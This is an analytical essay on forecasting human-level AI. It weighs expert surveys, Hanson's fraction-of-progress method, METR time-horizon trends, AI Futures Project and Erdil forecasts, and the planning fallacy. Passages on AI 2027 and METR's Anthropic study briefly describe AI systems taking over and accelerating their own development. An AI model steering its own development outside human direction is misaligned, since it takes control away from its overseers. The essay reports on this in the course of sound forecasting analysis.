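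The argument counts heavily against a wait of "many centuries" but much less against "at least a century". A hundred years of the same two trends would lead to training runs of 10³⁷ or 10³⁸ operations, and the 130 years behind Hanson's later date of 2150 would lead to about 10⁴². Both figures lie inside the biological-anchors range. For the 142-year median among veterans in the 2016 survey, Shulman and Xu calculate 10⁴³, which they call more arguable but still extremely high. The argument also weakens the optimists' case somewhat, because the computation used by the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and nobody can keep that up for the thirty-odd years that the short extrapolations assume.

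Shulman and Xu conclude that progress towards human-level AI, as experts perceive it, must be concentrated near the end. They compare it to a fortune growing at 10% a year, which takes 217 years to go from one dollar to a billion and only 24 more to reach ten billion. If the owner saw at year 217 that he had a tenth of his target and multiplied the time by ten, he would expect to need 2,174 years in total. They think abilities may work in the same way. Chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of the time evolution took to produce humans, and after more than 90% of the growth in brain size, yet few people would say that an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities was 90% of the way to human level.

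### A pace that grows

How much acceleration would it take to reconcile a small fraction with a date a few decades away? Suppose a subfield's yearly progress grows at a continuous rate *g*, and that the subfield covered a fraction *f* of the distance in its first 20 years. The total time *T* from the start of that period to human level then satisfies

e^(*gT*) = 1 + (e^(20*g*) − 1)/*f*

and *T* − 20 years remain. As *g* approaches zero, this becomes the constant-rate formula.

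| Distance covered in 20 years | *g* = 0 | *g* = 2% | *g* = 5% | *g* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 years left | 176 | 83 | 45 |
| 5% | 380 | 99 | 51 | 29 |
| 10% | 180 | 69 | 38 | 22 |
| 20% | 80 | 42 | 25 | 15 |

Even 2% growth, which a researcher might easily overlook, cuts the typical answer in Hanson's sample from 380 years to 99.

For a 5% answer to agree with a direct answer of 40 years, *T* must be 60. If *x* = e^(20*g*), the condition becomes (*x*³ − 1)/(*x* − 1) = 20, or *x*² + *x* + 1 = 20. The positive solution is *x* ≈ 3.89, so *g* is about 6.8% a year. For a 10% answer, the right-hand side is 10 and *g* is about 4.7% a year.

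At 6.8% the pace doubles roughly every ten years, so an expert with twenty years in the field ought to have noticed almost twice as much progress in the second decade as in the first. But most of the respondents who told Hanson about the pace had seen no acceleration, or only a recent one. If the past pace continues, a small fraction, little or no acceleration, and a date a few decades away cannot all be true, though any two of them can.

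An expert can hold all three by expecting the acceleration to start later. If a subfield covered 5% at a steady pace and has to finish in 40 more years, its pace must grow by about 8.9% a year, ending about 35 times faster than before. Twenty years of work on robotic grasping or analogical reasoning provides little evidence about whether this will happen. The evidence would have to come from outside the subfield, for example from investment, chips, general-purpose methods, or the use of AI in AI research. This is the best reason to think a field-wide forecast can capture something the subfield answers miss.

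### Separate finishes or a common method

Subfields move at different speeds, so a forecaster also needs a rule for combining them. For example, three subfields might have covered 1%, 5% and 20% of the distance in twenty years.

| What human-level AI requires | Constant pace | *g* = 5% | *g* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every subfield finishes separately | 1,980 years left | 83 | 45 |
| The middle subfield finishes | 380 | 51 | 29 |
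| The fastest subfield finishes, and its method solves the rest | 80 | 25 | 15 |

In his book on brain emulations, Hanson takes a position between the first two rows. He expects half of the subfields to reach human level in two to four centuries, and broadly capable AI to take longer because it probably needs most of them.

Reassigning researchers would do little to change this. At a constant pace, the three subfields need 2,000, 400 and 100 years of one team's work, or 2,500 in all. If three teams could switch between problems with no loss of skill, they would need 833 years in total, of which 813 remain. Shortening the forecast from centuries to decades requires either a method that works across subfields or a growing pace. A growing pace also makes the choice of rule matter less, because the interval between the first and last finishers shrinks from 1,900 years to 58 at 5% annual growth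 and to 30 at 10%.

Several AI problems now share a common method. A single large language model can translate, answer questions, write programs and describe pictures, which researchers in 2012 mostly pursued as separate problems. A specialist in one of them had no reason then to count better text prediction as progress on their own problem. Such transfer has limits, since a better language model does not obviously improve a robot's hands. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so one slow subfield can delay it, whereas a forecast about office work can leave that subfield out.

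Forecasting AI as a whole does not necessarily produce early dates. One model that Epoch AI reviewed estimates the fraction of necessary insights that researchers have already found, and assumes that they will keep finding them at a linear rate. This is close to Hanson's method applied to all of AI, and it gives a median later than 3000 and only a 15% chance by 2100. Cotra's model, which projects growth in computing power and better algorithms, has a median of 2052. The two forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about growth.

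### The length of a task

The most prominent field-wide forecasts of 2025 and 2026 start from measurements of AI systems, so they depend less on researchers' impressions. The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. METR times people on a set of tasks, mainly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The system's *time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A system with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, however long the system itself takes.

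METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. A forum post on its 2026 revision, *METR Time Horizons*, describes the newer trend as tenfold a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year. At that rate, horizons would grow from one working week to one working year (about 2,000 hours) in just under two years, compared with a little over three years at the older rate.

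The trend holds up well to statistical checks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's estimates to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. That is only 1.2 doublings, so at the recent rate it would move a forecast date by about five months. One untested possibility is that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

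The scale also has a less obvious problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises nearly in proportion elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A system's time horizon could double almost four times between 2 and 30 minutes with little real improvement. This is a reason to distrust trend lines that run through that range, but it doesn't predict a slowdown for systems already past it.

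The weakest assumption in forecasts based on time horizons is that success on METR's tasks carries over to real work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that language models beat people on a reading comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks. It argues that METR's original study offers little evidence about when AI could replace most workers. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. One new task was to design an evaluation of AI systems. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

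Data from inside companies support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that the systems manage much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks (standardised tests). The length of tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy problems because a computer has to be able to mark the answers. His data cover only a few months, and he uses little or nothing from Anthropic, which had not released comparable figures.

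### Index points

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, put the frontier at 161 points, rising by 15 points a year. Unlike a time horizon, the index rises in roughly a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in such trends by fitting several curves to four measures of capability and testing how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, systems trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

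The index has no score defined as human level. At the present rate, AI would reach that level in two years if it lies 30 points above the frontier, and in ten years if it lies 150 points above. A forecaster has to estimate the distance by judgement, as Hanson also asks his respondents to do.

The choice of scale matters here as much as it does for the growing fortune. The AI Futures Project treats the index as rising by a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in *effective compute*, the computing power used in training adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It also finds that the leading company's annualised revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points. The same year's progress can therefore look like 15 more points or ten times as much revenue. A researcher who thinks in something like index points could honestly report a steady pace, while an investor watching revenue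 sees explosive growth. Hanson now tracks AI by its share of income. If revenue kept growing at this rate, AI would look far from human level on that measure for a long time and then cover the remaining distance in a few years.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project builds acceleration directly into its forecasts. The group is known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over their own development. The group's model first forecasts when AI will reach the *automated coder* milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

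In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated when this would happen from three kinds of evidence: METR's time horizons, company revenue, and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The group gave uplift the most weight. The simple version of its calculation assumes that uplift minus one, the part due to AI, grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

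That result depends more on the growth rate than on the starting point. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound for the current uplift, and using it would move the date by about two years, to spring 2030. Keeping the uplift at 2 and lengthening the doubling time from five months to a year would move it further, to late 2030. The growth rate is also hard to measure. The estimate comes largely from Anthropic employees' survey answers about their own speed, adjusted downwards by judgement.

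In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining points on the company's version of the ECI at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had earlier warned that the jump with Anthropic's model Mythos was a single data point and might come from an unusually large increase in compute that could not last. METR's finding makes that explanation less likely, and it also draws on newer unreleased models.

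Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists the caveats: the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gave very little weight to employees' claims that they worked up to 12 times faster. Anthropic's redactions limited how fully METR could explain its estimates. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreement among METR's staff.

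If the estimate is right, the pace at one company doubled in a year. Reconciling Hanson's typical fraction with a 40-year wait requires only one doubling per decade, but the doublings have to continue. If the pace of a 5% subfield doubled once and then stayed constant, the wait would fall from 380 years to 190.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect the acceleration to continue. They take METR's report to mean that AI has sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, all of them now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* sometime in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65%. A straight-line projection of AI's skill at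 choosing research directions gives July or September 2027, while the growth of self-reported uplift gives mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so they are less independent than their agreement suggests.

The group's dates have also moved a lot. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported a revision at the end of 2025 that pushed the main milestones back about three years. By April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Then in August, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues now think AI had produced by November. The group deserves credit for being open about this miss, but a model whose forecast was so far off within three months can't support a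 precise date.

### Erdil's slower forecast

Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, argued in 2025 for a median of about twenty years until AI can do all remote work, with a 30% chance that it happens within ten. Like the AI Futures Project, he forecasts AI as a whole, so they disagree about which trend to project and how long it will last.

No benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work, so Erdil uses the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia instead. He estimates that people earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide for work that could be done remotely, and asks when Nvidia's revenue would reach that amount. If it compounds at its historical rate, that would take seven or eight years. But he observed that since early 2023 Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen linearly, by about $20 billion a quarter, and at that pace it would take around 250 years. Erdil considers the linear projection clearly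 too pessimistic and the compound one too optimistic. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, and then growth slowed by a factor of ten.

In Erdil's preferred curve, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. Suppose revenue needs seven more doublings and the first takes a year. With no slowdown, all seven take seven years. With Erdil's slowdown they take 26, and if the growth rate halves each time they take 127. A modest-looking assumption about how growth slows can therefore turn a forecast of years into one of decades. Revenue is also an imperfect proxy, because Nvidia's sales measure what companies spend on AI, not the work they get out of it.

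Erdil also doubts that AI can greatly accelerate its own development through better software alone. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as ideas, and their job involves much more than writing code. He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. The Anthropic results are some evidence against his view, since AI seems to have sped up progress there without faster growth in training compute. But compute was still growing, and a factor of 1.7 is far below ten.

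Erdil also expects AI to lose much of its speed advantage on the jobs that remain. Computers are perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks that involve many steps and decisions. If machines need about as much computation as brains for such work, replacing remote workers would require an enormous number of chips. He calculates that in twenty years, if current price trends continue, $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

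### When each step costs more

The reductio also gives optimists a reason for caution. If computing power grew a thousandfold while AI covered only 5% of the distance, then each percentage point came with a fourfold increase. Hanson's respondents saw a steady pace because the inputs were growing exponentially, and the steady rise of the ECI may have the same cause. If progress follows the logarithm of inputs, its pace stays steady while the inputs multiply at a constant rate, and falls when investors or chip factories can no longer sustain that rate, even if total spending is still rising.

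Research may also get harder because people solve the easier problems first. Epoch AI notes that the linear rate of discovery in the model that counts insights is optimistic if researchers have found the easier insights first, and pessimistic if more investment speeds up discovery. A forecast that the field as a whole will reach human level within a few years therefore depends on AI already being close to that level, or on the inputs starting to multiply faster than they have, most plausibly because AI systems improve the algorithms.

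The Anthropic investigation is the most direct evidence so far that AI can provide such a boost. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi emphasises that METR observed no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration, but also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Infobae reports that METR's own view of those bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and METR said it was not confident that progress would avoid them for the next twelve months.

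## The case for trusting neither answer

A forecaster who chooses between the direct question and the fraction question has to assume that researchers hold an opinion about AI timelines and that one of the questions elicits it better. Some readers of the 2016 survey doubted that researchers held such an opinion. If replacing "task" with "occupation" moves the date by 77 years, respondents may be giving a number only because someone asked for one.

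Peter McCluskey (2017), in *Do AI Experts Exist?*, took the answers literally and got a period of about 75 years in which machines do every task better and more cheaply than people but cannot take over every job. He found some jobs that might fit, such as the Queen of England's, which consists mostly of having status, and those of New Jersey's petrol-station attendants, which the law protects. He doubted that machine-learning researchers had been thinking of these, and he decided to trust all predictions of human-level AI less. His 90% interval for its arrival widened from 10–300 years to 8–400. He counted years as the fastest brain emulations would experience them, so 400 could be far fewer on the calendar. The new interval is only 15% wider on a logarithmic scale, so he can't have been relying much on the researchers' dates before.

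Scott Alexander (2017), in *SSC Journal Club*, thought the gap made it hard to argue that AI experts have a strong opinion on the subject. He added that the averages hide enormous disagreement. Several respondents were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. Grace reportedly went further and said the survey had more or less shown that researchers' views are not a decent guide to what will happen. But the abstract of her 2017 paper gives the 45-year and 120-year figures in one sentence without mentioning that they conflict, so a hurried reader could take both for findings about the future.

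Some direct evidence suggests that many respondents had no view prepared. Grace and colleagues report that only 7.6% of those surveyed in 2023 said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that respondents chose not to think too hard about what they were predicting. Taken together, their answers imply two human generations in which AI does AI research better and more cheaply than people, yet the world stays normal.

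### Noise and bias

Answers can be noisy without being biased in a known direction. If each respondent makes an independent random error, the errors mostly cancel, and the average of 1,714 answers has an error about 41 times smaller than a typical individual's. Grace and colleagues note that averages of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate in other contexts. But a change of wording shifts a whole group of answers in the same direction, and a bigger sample can't average that away. It only gives a more precise estimate of how people respond to that wording. Grace and colleagues accept this, and count the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the pooled forecasts too.

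The survey's original charts can give the wrong impression because the narrow 95% band around the average curve shows only how precisely the pollsters measured the average. According to Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot.

We could call the answers biased in a known direction only if we knew the true date or had a good reason to think that respondents skew their answers in one direction. McCluskey suggested that researchers might want funders to believe that AI can solve its problems within a researcher's career, and voters to believe that their jobs are safe until today's workers have retired. HLMI dates would then be too early and FAOL dates too late. He recognized that this would mean most machine-learning researchers are liars or have so little idea of the timing that they don't notice their estimates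 shifting. Also, if the career motive affected the answers, researchers near retirement should name earlier dates, but in 2016 seniority made no difference to HLMI dates.

So the surveys give good evidence that expert answers are unstable, but very little evidence that they are consistently too early or too late. A reader who distrusts the experts for this reason should widen the range of dates in both directions rather than conclude that AI must be far away.

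Some apparent contradictions are also smaller than they look. Alexander was puzzled that about 40% of respondents thought the argument for an *intelligence explosion* (AI doing the research and so speeding up its own progress) more likely right than wrong, while the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would greatly surpass humans within two years of HLMI. But the argument in the questionnaire was about technological progress speeding up within five years. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years of HLMI and an 80% chance within thirty years. An even chance within five years falls between those two estimates.

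### Why jobs come later than tasks

The gap between HLMI and FAOL does not shrink in this way, because it already appears in the raw 2023 answers, which Adamczewski tabulates before any curve fitting.

| What respondents supplied | HLMI, median answer | FAOL, median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
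| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is large in both answer formats. For a 50% chance of HLMI, 85% of respondents gave 50 years or less, while the median answer for FAOL was more than 50 years.

Alexander treats the gap as a framing effect because he considers the two questions basically the same. Grace and colleagues are more careful, calling it a framing effect only insofar as HLMI and FAOL refer to the same event. The questionnaires differed in more than one noun, so the gap could have several explanations.

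Respondents may have understood "task" more narrowly than the pollsters intended. A task can sound like something short and well specified, such as transcribing a recording, while an occupation includes vague responsibilities and often physical work. The survey's examples encourage this reading. In 2023 it asked about 39 tasks, including folding laundry and writing a convincing Taylor Swift song, and the pooled forecasts gave all but six of them at least an even chance within ten years. The four example occupations included surgeon and AI researcher. If this explanation is right, the respondents' answers may be consistent, but the HLMI date is a forecast for machines that can do any well-defined task, and is much weaker evidence about when machines could replace all workers.

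Another possibility is that respondents estimated when machines will actually hold the jobs, despite the FAOL question's instruction to think about feasibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review written for decision-makers, says that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the definition excludes deployment. If specialists in forecasting can misread the definition, a researcher answering a survey quickly could too. McCluskey considered this explanation but found it felt like wishful thinking. It also assumes respondents believed that employers would leave better and cheaper machines unused for most of a century.

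The HLMI question alone told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", but this probably doesn't explain why the FAOL forecasts were so much later. Those who answered about FAOL may have allowed for wars or collapses, but the gap is very large. The pooled chance of HLMI reached 50% by 2047, while that of FAOL had reached only 20% by 2051. If the questions concerned the same event and this clause explained the whole difference, disruption would have to remove at least 30 of the 50 percentage points by 2047. Respondents would have to expect a disaster to intervene in at least three in five of the futures in which AI would otherwise have arrived by then. Yet 68% of participants in the same survey thought that HLMI, once it existed, was more likely to turn out well than badly.

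The remaining difference is the set of questions about particular jobs that came before FAOL. Respondents had just given a date for a job they expected to be among the last to be automated, so they could hardly give an earlier date for all jobs. The earlier questions also draw attention to how demanding the word "all" is. If four jobs each had an independent 50% chance of being automatable by 2060, the chance that all four would be is 1 in 16. Someone asked directly about "every task" may never think of this. Alexander offers a related idea based on near mode. Researchers deal with the difficulties of AI research every day but have only a vague idea of what writing a bestseller involves, which could be why they expected their own job to be the last of those listed to be automated.

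I put most weight on the narrow meaning of "task" and on the preliminary questions about jobs, because both change what respondents have in mind when they answer. According to Portfolio, the organisers were still unsure of the cause after the 2024 round. Changing one feature at a time would separate the explanations. This would take eight versions of the questionnaire to cover every combination of the two nouns, with or without the disruption clause and with or without the job questions.

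### What unsettled answers still reveal

Alexander thought the survey conveyed "more than zero information". People had often told him that no serious AI researcher saw any chance of human-level AI before 2050. The survey can refute that claim even though its average is unstable, because a few dozen of the researchers surveyed were certain that human-level AI would arrive by then.

A cautious reader can also look for conclusions that hold under either wording. In 2023 the pooled chance of HLMI reached 10% by 2027, and that of FAOL reached 10% by 2037, so even the later forecast includes some chance of an early arrival. But this 10% averages the views of people who disagree sharply. Among those who gave a probability for FAOL within ten years, the median answer was 0%, but a minority gave much higher answers, which raised the mean to 6%.

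Comparisons between rounds are more trustworthy than the dates themselves if the same wording distorts the answers by about the same amount each time. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. Forecasts for 32 tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Researchers may have had good reason to revise their HLMI and FAOL forecasts so much more than their forecasts for tasks like laundry or poker, or they may have been reacting to the excitement about ChatGPT.

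Grace and colleagues repeated the fraction question in 2023, and the median projection put human-level performance in a respondent's own area 19 years away. Asking directly gave 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. The 19-year figure is some evidence that the HLMI date isn't arbitrary, since it is similar but came from a quite different question.

The surveys give little support to the hope that case-based answers are more stable. The 2016 fractions implied a date of 2056 and the 2023 fractions imply 2042, a shift of 14 years, and the direct HLMI date moved by the same amount over that period. At a constant pace of progress, the implied date should not have moved. Different respondents and slightly different calculations may explain part of the change, and faster progress may explain more of it. None of these surveys tested how much the fraction answers depend on wording. The large framing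 effects all come from questions about dates, so they are little evidence of whether the fraction question would be less sensitive to wording.

### One curve from two questions

Adamczewski responds to the conflict by treating HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combining the answers. He first fits a new curve to each respondent's three points. The original analysts used a gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable parameters and so generally can't pass through all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski's more flexible curves match all three points exactly, though they hardly change the pooled result.

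He then combines the HLMI and FAOL curves. More people answered the HLMI question, so he resamples the FAOL answers to give both questions equal weight.

Finally, for each future year he takes the median of everyone's probabilities, whereas the original analysts took the mean. Averaging the years people gave would not work, because a few enormous answers raise the mean for a 50% chance of FAOL to about 784,000 years. Another standard method, the geometric mean of the odds, fails when people answer 0% or 100%, as many did.

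| Curve (2023 answers) | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by | Years from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 79 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 792 |
| Merged, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 55 |

(The published 50% date for FAOL is 2116, slightly later than the one in his table.)

The merged curve is the narrowest of the three, although it contains all the disagreement in the other two. This is because it uses the median, which ignores how far away the extreme answers are. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". The median can also be unstable when opinion is split, as it is over FAOL in 2080 and 2100, where many respondents are near 0% and many near 100%. If 51 of 100 people say 0% and the rest say 100%, the median is 0%. If two people then switched from 0% to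 100%, the median would jump to 100%, while the mean would rise only from 49% to 51%.

Merging also assumes that the two questions concern the same event. If respondents meant different things by tasks and occupations, 2073 is not a forecast of either event. The equal weighting is also a choice, and counting each respondent once instead would pull the curve towards HLMI.

Adamczewski anticipates the objection that expert opinion may be "undefined or unstable", in which case there is nothing to merge. He replies that the original analysts already combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also conflict, so anyone who refuses to merge on principle should reject that too. He also thinks that reporting the results separately invites selective quotation. He checked 20 articles citing the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a figure for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only HLMI, and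 one gave both.

He recommends quoting a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 instead of 2073 alone, with the spread of opinion around each where possible. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Those ranges show the state of expert opinion much better than the curve does.

### A vote share reported as a probability

A dispute in late 2025 showed that analysts can also introduce an error after the experts have answered. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario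 was ambitious. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents could not choose less progress than this, and Bouchard worried that the scenarios would anchor their expectations too high.

One of the report's authors replied that the question asked which scenario *best matched* reality, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. The reply answers the complaint about a missing option but not the one about anchoring, which only a reworded question could test. The software part of the slow scenario now looks less extreme than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by May 2026 METR had measured a model that succeeded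 80% of the time on software tasks that take people about three hours.

Bouchard's other objection was decisive. In its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had written that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But the question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, so the 23% was a predicted share of votes. Someone 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and someone 99% sure of it would both answer 30%. Bouchard compared this to asking what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. An expert who puts the chance of an eruption at 51% should expect practically all of them to say yes.

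If respondents report the average share of panellists they expect to pick a scenario, they are giving the probability that a randomly chosen panellist will pick it. This equals the probability that the scenario is the best match only if the 2030 panel agrees almost unanimously and judges correctly.

The author at first defended the use of probabilities and offered only to add the words "best matching". After further argument, in which the blogger titotal played an important part, the institute changed both the report and the announcement. By 2 December 2025 the report said that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

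In its spring 2026 round, the institute asked directly for the probability that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80% and, assuming this happens, gave a median year of 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. If we treat the medians as one person's forecast and include the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057. The panel's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work and lets the machines cost up to five times as much as people, so it should be easier to reach than HLMI. Yet 2057 is 15 years later than the 2042 date that AI researchers gave for HLMI at the end of 2024. The need for most panellists to agree might explain some of the gap, and the two surveys had different respondents.

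## Does attention to particulars improve a forecast?

Hanson's case for the fraction question depends on his claim, made to AI Impacts, that people who think about a particular problem notice its difficulties, while people who think about a whole field trust simple theories too much. Psychologists who study planning have found what looks like the opposite, that people who focus on the details of their own project usually expect to finish it too soon.

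Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the *planning fallacy* in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, describe it as a confident belief that one's own project will go as planned, even when one knows that most similar projects have run late. One of their examples is the Sydney Opera House. The original estimates, from 1957, were that it would open early in 1963 and cost $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million.

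The two claims seem to conflict only because "attention to detail" covers two separate choices. The first is how concretely to describe the subject of the forecast, for example as "AI" or as "robotic grasping". The second is whether to imagine the steps to completion or to extrapolate from the pace of similar work in the past.

| | Imagined path to the finish | Past rates |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a whole | A scenario in which AI systems take over their own development | The trend in time horizons, or in spending on chips |
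| One subfield | A robotics team's plan for solving grasping | The fraction question |

The planning fallacy is a fault of the left-hand column, which corresponds to the inside view. Hanson's claim about near and far mode concerns the difference between the rows. The fraction question is concrete and also uses past rates, which is why Grace could call it an outside view. The direct question doesn't tell researchers which column to use, though she thinks it invites the left one. (Buehler and colleagues use "case-based" in a different sense, for the details of the task at hand that people rely on when they take an inside view. The fraction question asks for something closer to what they call distributional information, the record of past work.)

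### Plans and past records

In the first of five studies with university students, Buehler and colleagues asked 37 who were close to finishing an honours thesis to predict when they would submit it. The 33 who submitted before the study ended had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the students met their best estimate, and about half missed even the date they had given on the assumption that everything went as badly as possible. Müller and Bostrom's respondents saw a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2075. If AI researchers were as overconfident as these students, the chance would be closer to 50%.

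The thesis students' predictions were still informative. Predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.77, so students who expected to take longer generally did. Experts' dates for AI achievements could likewise all be too early and still be in roughly the right order.

Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to talk aloud as they forecast when they would finish a school project. In the 67 audible recordings, plans for the project made up 71% of the average student's thoughts, possible future problems 3%, and memories of past problems 1%. The students hardly thought about obstacles even though they had a particular project in mind, so concreteness alone does not have the effect Hanson expects. Hanson, however, asks veterans about what has happened rather than what they intend to do.

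A further experiment tested whether thinking about the past corrects the optimism. The 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer recorded when they finished. Before predicting when they would finish, one group recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A second group also worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they kept to that habit, and wrote a plausible story in which that happened. A control group did none of this.

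| Before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Average bias | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.3 days too early | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 1.0 day too early | 2.0 days |
| Recalled them and linked them to the tutorial | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.1 day too early | 1.9 days |

Recalling the past made little difference until students had to connect it with the present task. This favours Hanson's procedure, in which the expert reports a past rate and somebody else projects it forward, so the expert cannot set the past aside. But even in the group without bias, the predictions missed by as much as everyone else's, with some now too late and others too early.

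The same data also count against Hanson's procedure. The students remembered finishing typical assignments 1.3 days before the deadline. Projecting mechanically from that habit gives a forecast of about 9.2 days, averaged over the two deadlines, but the students took 6.7. The forecast is therefore 2.5 days too late on average, nearly twice the control group's bias in the other direction. Buehler and colleagues do not know why the students finished earlier than their history implied. They concluded that they had no compelling evidence that people can forecast more accurately by using memories of their own performance.

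### Too little optimism to close the gap

If Grace is right that the direct question brings out the planning fallacy, a direct answer of 40 years should be longer, and the studies give some idea of how much longer.

| Project | Predicted | Actual | Overrun factor | 40 years with the same overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 days | 55.5 days | 1.6 | 65 years |
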